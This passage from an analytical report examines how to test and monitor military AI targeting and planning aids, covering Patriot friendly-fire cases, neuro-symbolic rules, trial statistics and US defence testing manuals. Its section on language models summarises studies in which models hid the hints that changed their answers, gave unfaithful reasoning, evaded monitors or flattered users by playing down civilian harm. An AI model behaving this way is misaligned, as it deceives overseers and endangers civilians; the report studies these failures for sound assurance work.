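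Gaps are less visible because many rule languages treat a fact that is missing from the data as false. That is reasonable for a list of rockets in stock, but not for protected sites in an area that nobody has surveyed. Rule 2 would allow the recommendation there because the data lists no hospital. A safer version distinguishes areas with no protected sites from areas that nobody has checked.

Rules 4 and 5 interact in an unintended way. When a sighting of a launcher gets too old, rule 4 sends a drone. If the launcher has gone, the drone photographs an empty field, but rule 5 still resets the age of the sighting, and rule 1 makes the field a target again. Whoever wrote rule 5 presumably assumed that the photograph would show the launcher.

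An engineer can check rules with five yes-or-no conditions by listing all 32 combinations, but 30 conditions produce more than a billion. Engineers therefore use a solver, a program that searches for a combination of facts satisfying a set of logical statements. They might ask for any situation in which the software recommends attacking a position within 500 metres of a listed site. The solver either returns an example or proves that there is none. Unlike a test of the classifier, the proof covers every possible input.

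However, the proof covers only the recorded position and the recorded list, so it can't catch the clinic missing from the list or the crane labelled as a launcher. A valid rule guarantees a true conclusion only when its premises are true. Rules leave a trace of which facts led to which conclusion, so an investigator can find the false fact afterwards. An officer can find it before the attack only by checking the facts as well as the reasoning.

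### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. Its software classified aircraft and missiles using programmed criteria rather than training on examples. Most of the failures involved written rules or missing information that those rules required.

A Patriot air defence battery has a radar, launchers and a control station with a small crew. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist, recalls an engineer telling him that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in much more crowded and ambiguous airspace. The Army initially advised crews not to use the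 automatic mode, but they used it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and its apparent success led the Army to rely on it.

#### The Tornado

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, describes a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. A symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. Their equipment automatically sent a query that friendly aircraft should answer. The Tornado did not answer, and the crew fired in self-defence.

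The software had classified the track from its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an answer. Its criteria were very broad because they had to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The battery also lacked information. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the simpler, unencrypted codes that coalition aircraft also used. These might not have helped if the whole transponder had lost power, but the inquiry counted their absence as a contributory factor. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with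 a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew followed their rules of engagement, which the inquiry judged too weak to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft.

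According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found no negligence by the crew and attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The RAF inquiry, more convincingly, listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Planners already had procedures for aircraft with failed transponders, so they knew such failures would happen. A rule that counts the lack of a transponder reply as evidence of an enemy will eventually be applied to a friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken.

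#### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Hawley explains that the commanders apparently wanted a second check before any launcher fired.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying over central Iraq on their way back to their carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays Central Command's summary of what followed. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile, and the command centre designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The reports made everyone more confident, and the second battery launched two interceptors, which killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets.

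The two batteries' reports may not have been independent. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could generate a false missile track. If that happened, the second battery's report came partly from the same interference as the first, and counting both would be like counting a copied intelligence report twice. Hawley writes that there was no missile, and that the interceptor searched for one with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

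Accounts of the order to fire differ. The Washington Post says the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley says the officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare, and had forgotten or did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's summary as saying the centre violated procedures by ordering the battery to "launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version.

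If Hawley is right, this was an unintended combination of rules. The system fired when it was in automatic mode, a track was classified as a ballistic missile, and a launcher was ready. Commanders had added standby as a safeguard, but it meant that an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. A solver checking whether the system could fire without an order would have found this case immediately, if the model had included the new standby procedure as well as the software. But units change procedures like this during a war, when nobody is likely to be updating a formal model.

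#### Few missiles, many friends

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties through the same airspace. The board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare errors could cause a shootdown.

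*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US units, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives 25%, or three incidents in 12 engagements, because it includes the case where a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot fired on the battery. If there were 4 million observations of friendly aircraft, two shootdowns would be an error rate of one in 2 million. That rate and the 18% could both describe the same system, for the same reason that a 2% false-alarm rate swamped the launcher search.

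Some of the faults were already known. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted identification system had performed badly in many exercises. Hawley reports that earlier tests of Patriot had revealed misclassified tracks, but the crews' training never covered them. He calls such incidents "normal accidents", Perrow's term for failures that follow from complex, fast-moving systems. *Machine Failing* argues that this explanation fits the false track better than the identification problems, which users had reported and the development process had failed to fix. That distinction seems right. Narrower criteria might well have saved the Tornado's crew, although better rules alone would not have saved White.

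The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists later changes, including better satellite communications and software that identifies and correlates tracks more accurately. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of upgraded software, particularly when crews faced situations they had not been trained for.

### Joining rules to a learning component

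Patriot's rules worked on radar tracks. When the facts come from a trained network, engineers can combine the network with rules in several ways, which is called neuro-symbolic AI. Hagos and Rawat write the general form as *y* = *g*(*f*, *z*), where *f* is the network's output, *z* is the information from the rules, and *g* is whatever combines them. They point out that *g* can vary widely. Rules can filter the network's output, guard its actions or shape its training.

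#### Filtering the output

In the invented headquarters, the classifier marked 90 real launchers and 198 other objects, so 31% of its alarms were right. The developers now add a rule that passes a mark only if the store holds a radio signal from about the same place and time. In a trial, 85% of the real launchers and 10% of the false alarms pass. The table shows what happens then, and what happens if the enemy adapts. (The fractions are averages over many searches.)

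| | Launchers passed | False alarms passed | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Rule, as in the trial | 76.5 | 19.8 | 79% |
| Decoys transmit, and 60% of false alarms pass | 76.5 | 118.8 | 39% |
| Launchers keep quiet, and only 20% of them pass | 18 | 19.8 | 48% |

The rule more than doubles the share of alarms that are right, but it misses 13.5 launchers that the classifier had found. Most of the benefit disappears when the decoys transmit. The classifier, the rule and the software are the same in every row that uses the rule. Only the enemy's behaviour has changed, and a proof about the rule would not reveal that change.

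The headquarters would do better to use the rule to sort marks than to discard them. In the trial, about 7% of the marks without a signal were still launchers, compared with 1% of all objects in the search area. Analysts could open the matched marks first and the others when they have time. Staff should also track how many marks pass each week, because a sudden rise or fall may be the first sign that the enemy has noticed the rule.

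#### Guarding the actions

A rule can also block an action while the system is running. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues describe a "shield", a program that engineers derive from a written safety requirement and a simplified model of the surroundings. The shield checks each action the learning component chooses and replaces any that could lead to a violation.

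The shield has to rule out every state from which a violation is unavoidable, so checking only the next step is not enough. Suppose software steers the invented headquarters' drones and must keep them out of a neighbouring country's airspace. A fast drone heading for the border may already be unable to turn in time while it is still inside the permitted area. The shield's guarantee is strong as long as the model is right about things like the wind and the drone's position. If jamming shifts the reported position by two kilometres, the shield will enforce the border in the wrong place.

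#### Building rules into training

The third method changes what the network learns. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Jingyi Xu and colleagues, 2018) adds a penalty to the usual training loss. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy a rule.

For example, a rule might state that an object cannot be both a launcher and a crane. A network that scores the two labels separately could give an image 0.7 for launcher and 0.4 for crane. If these are treated as independent probabilities, the chance that both are true is 0.28, so the chance that the outputs satisfy the rule is 0.72 and the penalty is 0.33. Lowering the crane score to 0.1 reduces the penalty to 0.07. Lowering the launcher score to 0.1 instead reduces it to 0.04, even if the object is a launcher, because the penalty doesn't depend on which label is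 correct.

This kind of training can help when labels are scarce, because the training program can still check the network's output for every unlabelled image against the rule. It does not guarantee that the finished network's output will satisfy the rule on a new image, so a rule that must always hold still needs a filter or a guard.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also satisfy every rule in training while getting the underlying concepts wrong. Emanuele Marconato, Stefano Teso, Antonio Vergari and Andrea Passerini analysed these "reasoning shortcuts" in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023).

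Suppose a network in the invented headquarters reports two concepts from an image, whether it shows a hospital and whether it shows a water plant. A rule then forbids a strike if either is present. The developers label the training images only "strike forbidden" or "strike allowed", because that takes less work than labelling each building. The network could learn to report every hospital as a water plant and vice versa. The rule would be correct and the final answers would all be right, because the rule forbids a strike in both cases.

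An image can contain only a hospital, only a water plant, both, or neither. To get every label right, the network must report "neither" when the image contains neither building. In each of the other three cases, it can report any of the three combinations that include at least one building. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of reading the images that fit every label, and only one of them is correct.

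The mistake matters once somebody uses the concepts for something else. If a new rule sets a safety distance of 500 metres for hospitals and 200 metres for water plants, a network that has swapped the two will allow strikes 300 metres from a hospital. Marconato and colleagues give an example from driving, where a car should stop for both pedestrians and red lights. A network that confuses the two will still stop correctly. But an emergency vehicle that uses the same network and is allowed to cross red lights may drive into pedestrians.

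More data of the same kind does not help, because all 27 readings fit any number of such images. If the developers add a second label for whether the site is medical, the possible readings fall from 27 to 4, and the remaining errors concern only whether a hospital also has a water plant beside it. Labelling the buildings directly, in every possible combination, leaves only the correct reading. Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts in three well-known ways of combining rules with networks, and none of the remedies they tested worked in every case.

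Later research has also tried to make networks show when their concepts are doubtful. *BEARS* (Marconato and colleagues, 2024) trains several versions of a network that satisfy the rules with different concepts, and averages their outputs. If one version reports a hospital and another a water plant, the average shows low confidence in both, although the final answer remains certain. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (Emile van Krieken and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network that treats its concepts as independent, as many existing designs do, cannot express certain kinds of doubt, such as "one of these is a hospital and the other is a water plant, but it is unclear which". Such a network may be confident in a shortcut because it cannot represent the alternative.

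Most of these experiments used handwritten digits, simple shapes or driving scenes, so they don't measure how often shortcuts occur in military systems. They do show that accurate final answers are poor evidence that a network has learned the intended meanings of the words in its rules. Testers need to check the concepts separately, using labels kept out of training.

#### DARPA's programme

In 2022, DARPA announced a programme called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning. It aimed to combine learning with symbolic reasoning so that people could judge from evidence whether a system is safe to use. The planned demonstration was an autonomous reconnaissance mission in a busy city, in which software would map friendly, hostile and neutral parties, threats and safe routes.

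DARPA has published much more about these aims than about measured results. Research teams have published individual methods, often with tests in simulators, but these do not measure how much more dependable the combination is overall. The DARPA-supported simulated-city study by Ngu and colleagues suggests that the combination will reduce false detections but will not recover missed objects. Hagos and Rawat's prediction that neuro-symbolic AI will drive the future battlefield goes well beyond this evidence.

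### Language models as reasoners

A large language model can appear to do the reasoning component's job without anyone writing rules. Staff can give it the rules of engagement in ordinary prose, describe a launcher beside a hospital, and ask what to do. The model can also respond to situations that no rule writer foresaw.

A rule engine derives a conclusion only if the stated rules and facts imply it. A language model produces text one piece at a time, according to probabilities learned in training, so its conclusion need not follow from the rules. Rewording the question may change the answer. Engineers can have the model translate the written doctrine into formal rules and let a solver draw the conclusion, which makes the last step reliable. The translation can still be wrong, so somebody who knows the doctrine has to check it.

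When rule 2 blocks an attack, the trace records the calculation that blocked it. A language model may write "I advise against the attack because of the hospital", but that explanation is also generated text, and something other than the hospital may have determined its advice.

To test whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer, researchers change the input and check whether the explanation mentions the change. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints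 into questions for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When the hints changed the answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

More encouragingly, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model's written reasoning is more informative when the task is too hard for the model to do without it. A model can use a simple hint without mentioning it, but has more trouble hiding a long calculation. Companies have since replaced the models in all three studies, so the percentages are out of date. Together, the studies suggest that checking a model's written reasons can reveal mistakes but can't show that there are none.

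Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, propose that the Pentagon consider buying only systems with faithful, human-readable reasoning traces. They also warn of sycophancy, in which a model tells its users what they want to hear, for example by playing down civilian harm. Faithful traces are a good aim, but a contract can't secure them unless the buyer can test for faithfulness. The invented headquarters could start by asking the system the same question twice, once with a note that the commander favours the attack. If the estimate of civilian harm falls and the written reasons don't mention the note, the reasons are not a full account of the answer.

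### The US Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force compared machine-generated plans with human ones in a series of tests called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The software tools produced courses of action (candidate plans for a commander). The tools came from several developers and may have worked in different ways, so the results are evidence about planning software in general rather than about language models.

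In the second experiment, a two-week event in Las Vegas in July and August, companies and Air Force programmers built tools alongside the people who would use them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Air Force said the software was on par with people in accuracy, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

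Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in Breaking Defense (2025). He said the algorithms had been about 400 times faster than the human staff, but not all of their plans would have worked, and people would have to check them "for the foreseeable future". One person checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each would need 100 hours, and if 70% were valid, 1,800 would not be.

The third experiment, in the autumn, compared tools from six developers with planners from the United States, Canada and Britain, according to Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners in Advanced Battle Management* (2026). The tasks included planning airstrikes, rerouting aircraft after damage to a base and defending a disabled ship. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools took less than a minute and 97% of the best tool's plans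 were viable and tactically valid, while people typically took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans met that standard. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told the Air Force that his team saw no hallucinations (invented information).

The difference between 97% and 48% is large, but the comparison favours the machines because it sets the best of six tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* notes that Air Force training does not usually cover this kind of scenario, so the planners may have done worse than they would on familiar work. The Air Force ran the experiment and evaluated the plans itself. Evaluation by an outside panel that did not know which plans came from machines would provide stronger evidence.

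A perfect score would mean only that the evaluators thought a plan could work, since nobody carried out the plans against an enemy. The speed advantage is easier to believe than the quality advantage, and it is useful if the headquarters can check plans quickly enough. Written rules can reject any plan that needs more fuel than an aircraft carries or sends two aircraft to the same refuelling slot, but a person still has to judge whether the remaining plans make tactical sense.

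## Testing the combined system, before use and after every change

A system can perform badly even when every part passes its own tests. Suppose that in the invented headquarters, the data store receives usable images of 90% of the launchers that drones fly over. The classifier finds 90% of the launchers in those images, and the radio-signal rule passes 85% of the ones the classifier finds. The targeting officer then gets recommendations for only about 69% of the launchers (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85), even though all three suppliers may have met their requirements.

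### Faults that coincide

The multiplication is exact if testers measured each stage on the previous stage's output. If suppliers tested their products separately, multiplying the results assumes that the faults are independent. A snowstorm with jamming breaks that assumption because fewer images arrive, the classifier does worse on them, and the receivers miss the radio signals that the rule needs. The table splits the same invented averages into good and bad days.

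| | Usable images | Classifier finds | Rule passes | Launchers recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good days (three in four) | 98% | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| Bad days (one in four) | 66% | 66% | 55% | 24% |
| Average | 90% | 90% | 85% | 74% |

The average of 74% is higher than 69% because the faults now fall on the same launchers, and the system can lose each launcher only once. But on a bad day the officer sees fewer than a quarter of the launchers, and an enemy who can jam the links can partly determine which days are bad. The commander therefore needs a separate result for each set of conditions, measured on the whole chain.

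Systems can also conflict while each works as designed, and testing each one alone would not reveal the conflict. A student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), describes a scenario in which an enemy attacks a forward base. One AI system advises the regional command, another advises at the strategic level, and their recommendations contradict each other. As a result, the defenders might fail to stop the attack, or might not even fire at it.

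On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. GAO reported in 1992 that the battery's computer had been running for about 100 hours, during which a tiny timekeeping error had grown to a third of a second, so the software looked for the Scud more than half a kilometre from its real position. The mathematician Robert Skeel added in *SIAM News* that programmers had installed a more accurate time conversion in some parts of the program but not in others. Before that change, the software subtracted two times with the same error, so the errors cancelled, but afterwards they no longer did. Testing the new conversion by itself would not have revealed this problem, only that the conversion was more accurate.

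### How many trials are enough

Testers have to decide what counts as a failure before they count trials. For the invented headquarters, a more useful definition than a missed launcher is the officer approving an attack on something that isn't a launcher. Missed launchers would be a poor choice because the staff already know that they miss many. Testing for mistaken approvals requires the whole system, with staff at the screens.

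If the failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials produce no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 299 trials without a failure is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so testers who achieve this can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If they see one failure, they need 473 trials in total to make the same claim. To claim a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, they need 2,995 trials without a failure. The number of failure-free trials needed is approximately three divided by the rate.

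Good systems often fail this test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, gets through 299 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. If developers repeat a failed test until the system passes, the result means very little, because even a system with a true rate of 1% would have about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

The trials also have to be independent and representative of real use. If a drone takes 299 pictures of the same crane, testers learn only how the system handles that crane. At ten full trials a day, 299 trials would take a month and 2,995 would take 300 days. The companies behind Maven worked in 90-day cycles, so the software could change three times before the longer test ended. The headquarters' restrictions on its options left 32 configurations, and testing each one separately would require 32 × 299 = 9,568 trials.

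#### What a change does to old evidence

Trials without failures are evidence about the software tested, in the mix of conditions tested. Suppose the headquarters has established a failure rate below 1%, and the enemy then starts parking launchers under farm canopies, which none of the trials included. If 5% of future searches involve canopies and nobody knows how the system performs there, the worst-case failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6%. More trials in the old conditions could never bring this below 5%, so the headquarters needs trials with canopies.

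A new classifier or rule set could affect every search. The old trials remain useful if the new version behaves almost identically, which testers can check with little effort by running both versions on, say, 10,000 recorded cases. If the outputs differ in 40 cases, somebody has to review only those 40. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the US Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, suggests this technique, called differential testing. It can't reveal a mistake that both versions make. Recorded cases also can't show how staff would react to the new outputs, such as a sudden increase in marks.

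Frequent updates make the problem worse. Cruz and colleagues recommend updating training data monthly as one way to prevent misidentification. If every update produced a new classifier, testers would have to run about 100 trials a day to complete 2,995 before the next update.

#### The limit on proving very high reliability

For the most dangerous functions, even 2,995 trials are far too few. Civil aviation engineers often aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so a thousand copies of a system would have to run continuously for about 114 years to reach that total.

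In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if testers start with no knowledge of a program's reliability, then after a period without failures, the chance of another equally long one is only about even. After 299 trials without a failure, for example, the chance that the next 299 will also be free of failures is about 50%. Testers could claim more if they had strong reasons beforehand to think the program reliable, but then most of their confidence would come from those reasons rather than from the tests.

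In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered whether redundancy could get around the difficulty of measuring very rare failures by testing. Three programs that each fail once in a thousand uses would all fail together once in a billion, if their failures were independent. But to confirm independence, testers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, which is itself too rare to measure. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested the assumption of independence by having 27 teams or individuals write programs to the same specification. They ran each program a million times and found that the programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

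A decision-support system doesn't need to meet aviation's standard, since a person can reject its advice, but the acceptable error rate depends on how often people use it. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* cites Pentagon data that put the 2026 Iran campaign at 13,000 strikes in 38 days. If 0.1% of that many strikes were serious mistakes, that would be 13 mistakes; 1% would be 130. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what happened, but they suggest that even a system with 2,995 clean trials could do a lot of harm at that tempo.

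### Looking for failures by analysis

Trials sample what the system does, but rare combinations may never come up in the sample. Engineers can look for those combinations on paper. System-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control and feedback. The method works like this:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as an attack on a clinic, and the situations that could lead to them.
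2. Draw who or what controls each action, and what feedback each controller gets.
3. For each order or command, ask how it could cause harm if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late.
4. Work out why a controller might do that, including any mistaken belief about the state of the system.

In the invented headquarters, an officer forwards a recommendation at 10:00, and a colleague adds a clinic to the no-strike list at 10:05. The rules gave the right answer at 10:00. The analyst would ask how the firing unit learns that it must stop, and might discover that nobody has designed a cancel message. The same questions apply to the F/A-18 shootdown. According to Hawley, the officer ordered the launchers to ready status believing that this could not fire them, and nothing corrected that belief in time.

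#### The human-machine team

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a narrower method for analysing exchanges between people and software. It builds on earlier work that gives the person and the machine separate cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, because the two cycles may run at very different speeds.

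The analyst starts by drawing both sets of activities in parallel lanes, and then marks each place where one side's action becomes something the other side observes. For each of these exchanges, the analyst goes through a general list of possible failures. Some concern the person, who may use the output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. Others concern the machine:

- Accuracy: how often is the output acceptable?
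- Bias: do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- Variability: does the same input always produce the same output?
- Stability: does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- Uncertainty: how does the software handle doubtful inputs, and does it report its own doubt?
- Robustness: does performance decline gradually at the edge of the intended conditions?

The analyst next describes each relevant failure in terms of the specific task, and finally traces the failure's causes backwards and its effects forwards through the diagram.

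The worked example is an invented air traffic control system that recommends landing sequences. It can fail by making a recommendation that the controller can't understand in time. Tracing this failure forwards shows that the controller may ignore the software in future, or follow it without understanding it. Tracing it backwards shows that the cause may be unusual data, or a sequence that keeps changing after small changes in the input.

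The launcher search could have the same problem. If the software shows marks scored at 0.80 or above, the mark for a vehicle whose score wavers between 0.79 and 0.81 will keep appearing and disappearing. Larwood and colleagues mention hysteresis as one remedy. Here, the software would show a mark when its score reaches 0.80 and remove it only when the score falls below, say, 0.70. This steadies the screen but keeps some doubtful marks on it for longer.

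The method's advantage is that engineers can use it before any software exists. But the paper concentrates on the middle steps and leaves the final tracing to the analyst's judgement. It also reports no trial of whether analysts find more failures with the list than without it.

#### The Naval Postgraduate School's taxonomy

Johnson and colleagues cover a wider range of failures, grouped by what goes wrong: the software gives a poor recommendation, people and software work badly together, or an enemy attacks the system. Operators may distrust the software, rely on it too much or misunderstand it. An attacker may jam the system, corrupt its outputs, read its information or take control of it. The root causes include incomplete data and wrong labels before deployment, and corrupted data and operator errors afterwards. Johnson and colleagues propose four kinds of safety measure for these failures.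 The examples on the right come from the invented launcher search.

| Measure | Methods they list | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Models that designers can interpret; removal of inputs with no causal role | Hide the camera's serial number, so the classifier can't associate one camera with launchers |
| Safety reserves | Checked, representative training data; enough time for training and validation | Collect extra winter images before winter |
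| Safe fail | Human override; self-diagnosis by the software; explanations | Withhold recommendations when the no-strike list is out of date |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, warnings, continuing evaluation | Check a random sample of unmarked images every week |

The taxonomy works well as a checklist, but it includes no estimates of how common each failure is or how much each measure helps. "Safety reserves" is a loose analogy, because a bridge builder can calculate that a beam will carry twice the expected load, but nobody knows how many extra winter images would double a classifier's safety margin. Self-diagnosis may also fail, since software that was not trained on snow may be equally bad at recognising that snow is the problem.

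The human override that Johnson and colleagues recommend conflicts with their advice that decisions may have to become more automated when time is very short. More automation may be unavoidable in missile defence, but it removes the override when the system is under most pressure. Designers who expect to use the automatic mode should therefore test the system as though nobody will intervene.

#### Assurance cases

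An assurance case combines test and analysis results in one argument. Its writers state a main claim, divide it into smaller claims, and attach evidence to each. For the launcher search, the main claim might be that fewer than 1% of winter searches end in an approved attack on something other than a launcher. The smaller claims would cover the data, the classifier, the rules and the officer's checks. When developers replace the classifier, the document shows which claims the old evidence no longer supports.

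British defence has long required safety cases for equipment, but the method can fail badly. An RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard. The people involved had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Assigning a reviewer to attack the argument gives some protection against this. For each claim, the reviewer should ask what would make it false and who has checked for that.

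### Watching the system in service

Testing before use cannot cover every new way an enemy may try to deceive the system, so staff have to keep checking afterwards. They can monitor the inputs, the outputs and what later turns out to be true. Changes in image brightness, camera angle or the number of objects marked may reveal drift, a gradual move away from the conditions in the tests. If the hypothetical classifier usually marks about 40 objects a day and the marks are independent, chance alone should rarely take the number below 21 or above 59. A number outside that range is worth investigating, although the cause may simply be that more launchers have arrived.

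Misses are much harder to monitor. In the earlier search of 10,000 objects, the classifier left 9,712 unmarked, and ten of them were launchers. Analysts checking unmarked objects at random would have to look at nearly a thousand on average to find one launcher. An easier check is to park 20 friendly launchers where the drones will pass. If the classifier normally finds 18 and this week finds 11, something has almost certainly changed. The result applies only to launchers that look like the friendly ones.

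How much of this happens in practice is uncertain. When GAO surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, those on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so ten projects are a small sample. Some of the ten were also at an early stage, although monitoring is easier to build in then than to add later.

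#### Retesting and rollback

A headquarters should decide in advance which events require a new test, because staff under pressure will find reasons to continue without one. These events should include any serious incident and any new classifier, rule set, sensor, season or enemy tactic. A new enemy tactic is easy to overlook because no engineer has changed anything. The size of the retest can depend on the change. New text on a button might need an hour with a few users, while a new classifier needs trials of the whole chain.

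Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is the quickest response to a bad update. Restoring the classifier, rules and thresholds together is safest, because the old classifier may never have been tested with the new rules. The bad version's marks remain in the data store after the rollback and may still influence drone routes and estimates of enemy strength, so staff need to find those marks by version number and flag them.

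#### When the network fails

Networks fail in war, so designers have to decide what the system does with missing inputs. The table gives possible rules for the invented headquarters.

| Lost input | What can continue | What should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to the no-strike list | The search, with the age of the last copy on the screen | Recommendations to attack |
| Radio intercepts | Marks from images, in order of score | Treating the lack of a signal as evidence against a launcher |
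| Link to the data store | Local searches using saved records | Claims that other units have confirmed a sighting |

A train can usually stop when its signals fail, but a headquarters under missile attack has no equally harmless option, because withholding a recommendation may leave a launcher free to fire. Commanders should therefore choose the system's degraded modes beforehand, considering the harm that inaction could cause, and testers should try every one. They should also test the return to normal operation, when hours of delayed reports may arrive at once and be mistaken for current ones.

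#### Incident records

After a mistake, investigators need to reconstruct what the officer saw, so the record should contain the software versions, the input, the score, the rules that ran, the age of the data, the officer's decision and what staff later found on the ground. It should include near misses, such as a crane that an officer rejected at the last moment, because they are far more common than disasters and have many of the same causes. Engineers can add each case to the tests that every new version must pass. People are more likely to report near misses if reporting them doesn't automatically lead to punishment.

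### The rules in late 2026

The Department of Defense manual, which took effect on 9 December 2024, governs operational testing, in which representative users try a system under realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which examines the system's lethality and how well it survives attack. It requires testers to evaluate models together with the other components and the people who use them, and to consider both each model and the combined result.

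The manual's best feature is a reserved set of test data. Developers and testers share an ordinary test set so that they measure the same thing. A separate, independent set is hidden from the developers, because developers who see the same test repeatedly tend to fit their model to it. This hidden set must include examples unlike the training data. The manual also requires monitoring plans, criteria for retesting after fielding, and support for returning to earlier versions or safer modes.

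The manual lets each program set its own number of trials and acceptable failure rates. That is reasonable for rules that cover everything from logistics software to missile defence, but a program can follow the procedures and still collect weak evidence. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods mature, so it does not cover the language models that US forces now use in planning and targeting.

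The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the testing that engineers do during development. The office responsible for it acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that many AI components have become hard to test comprehensively and that the tools are still emerging.

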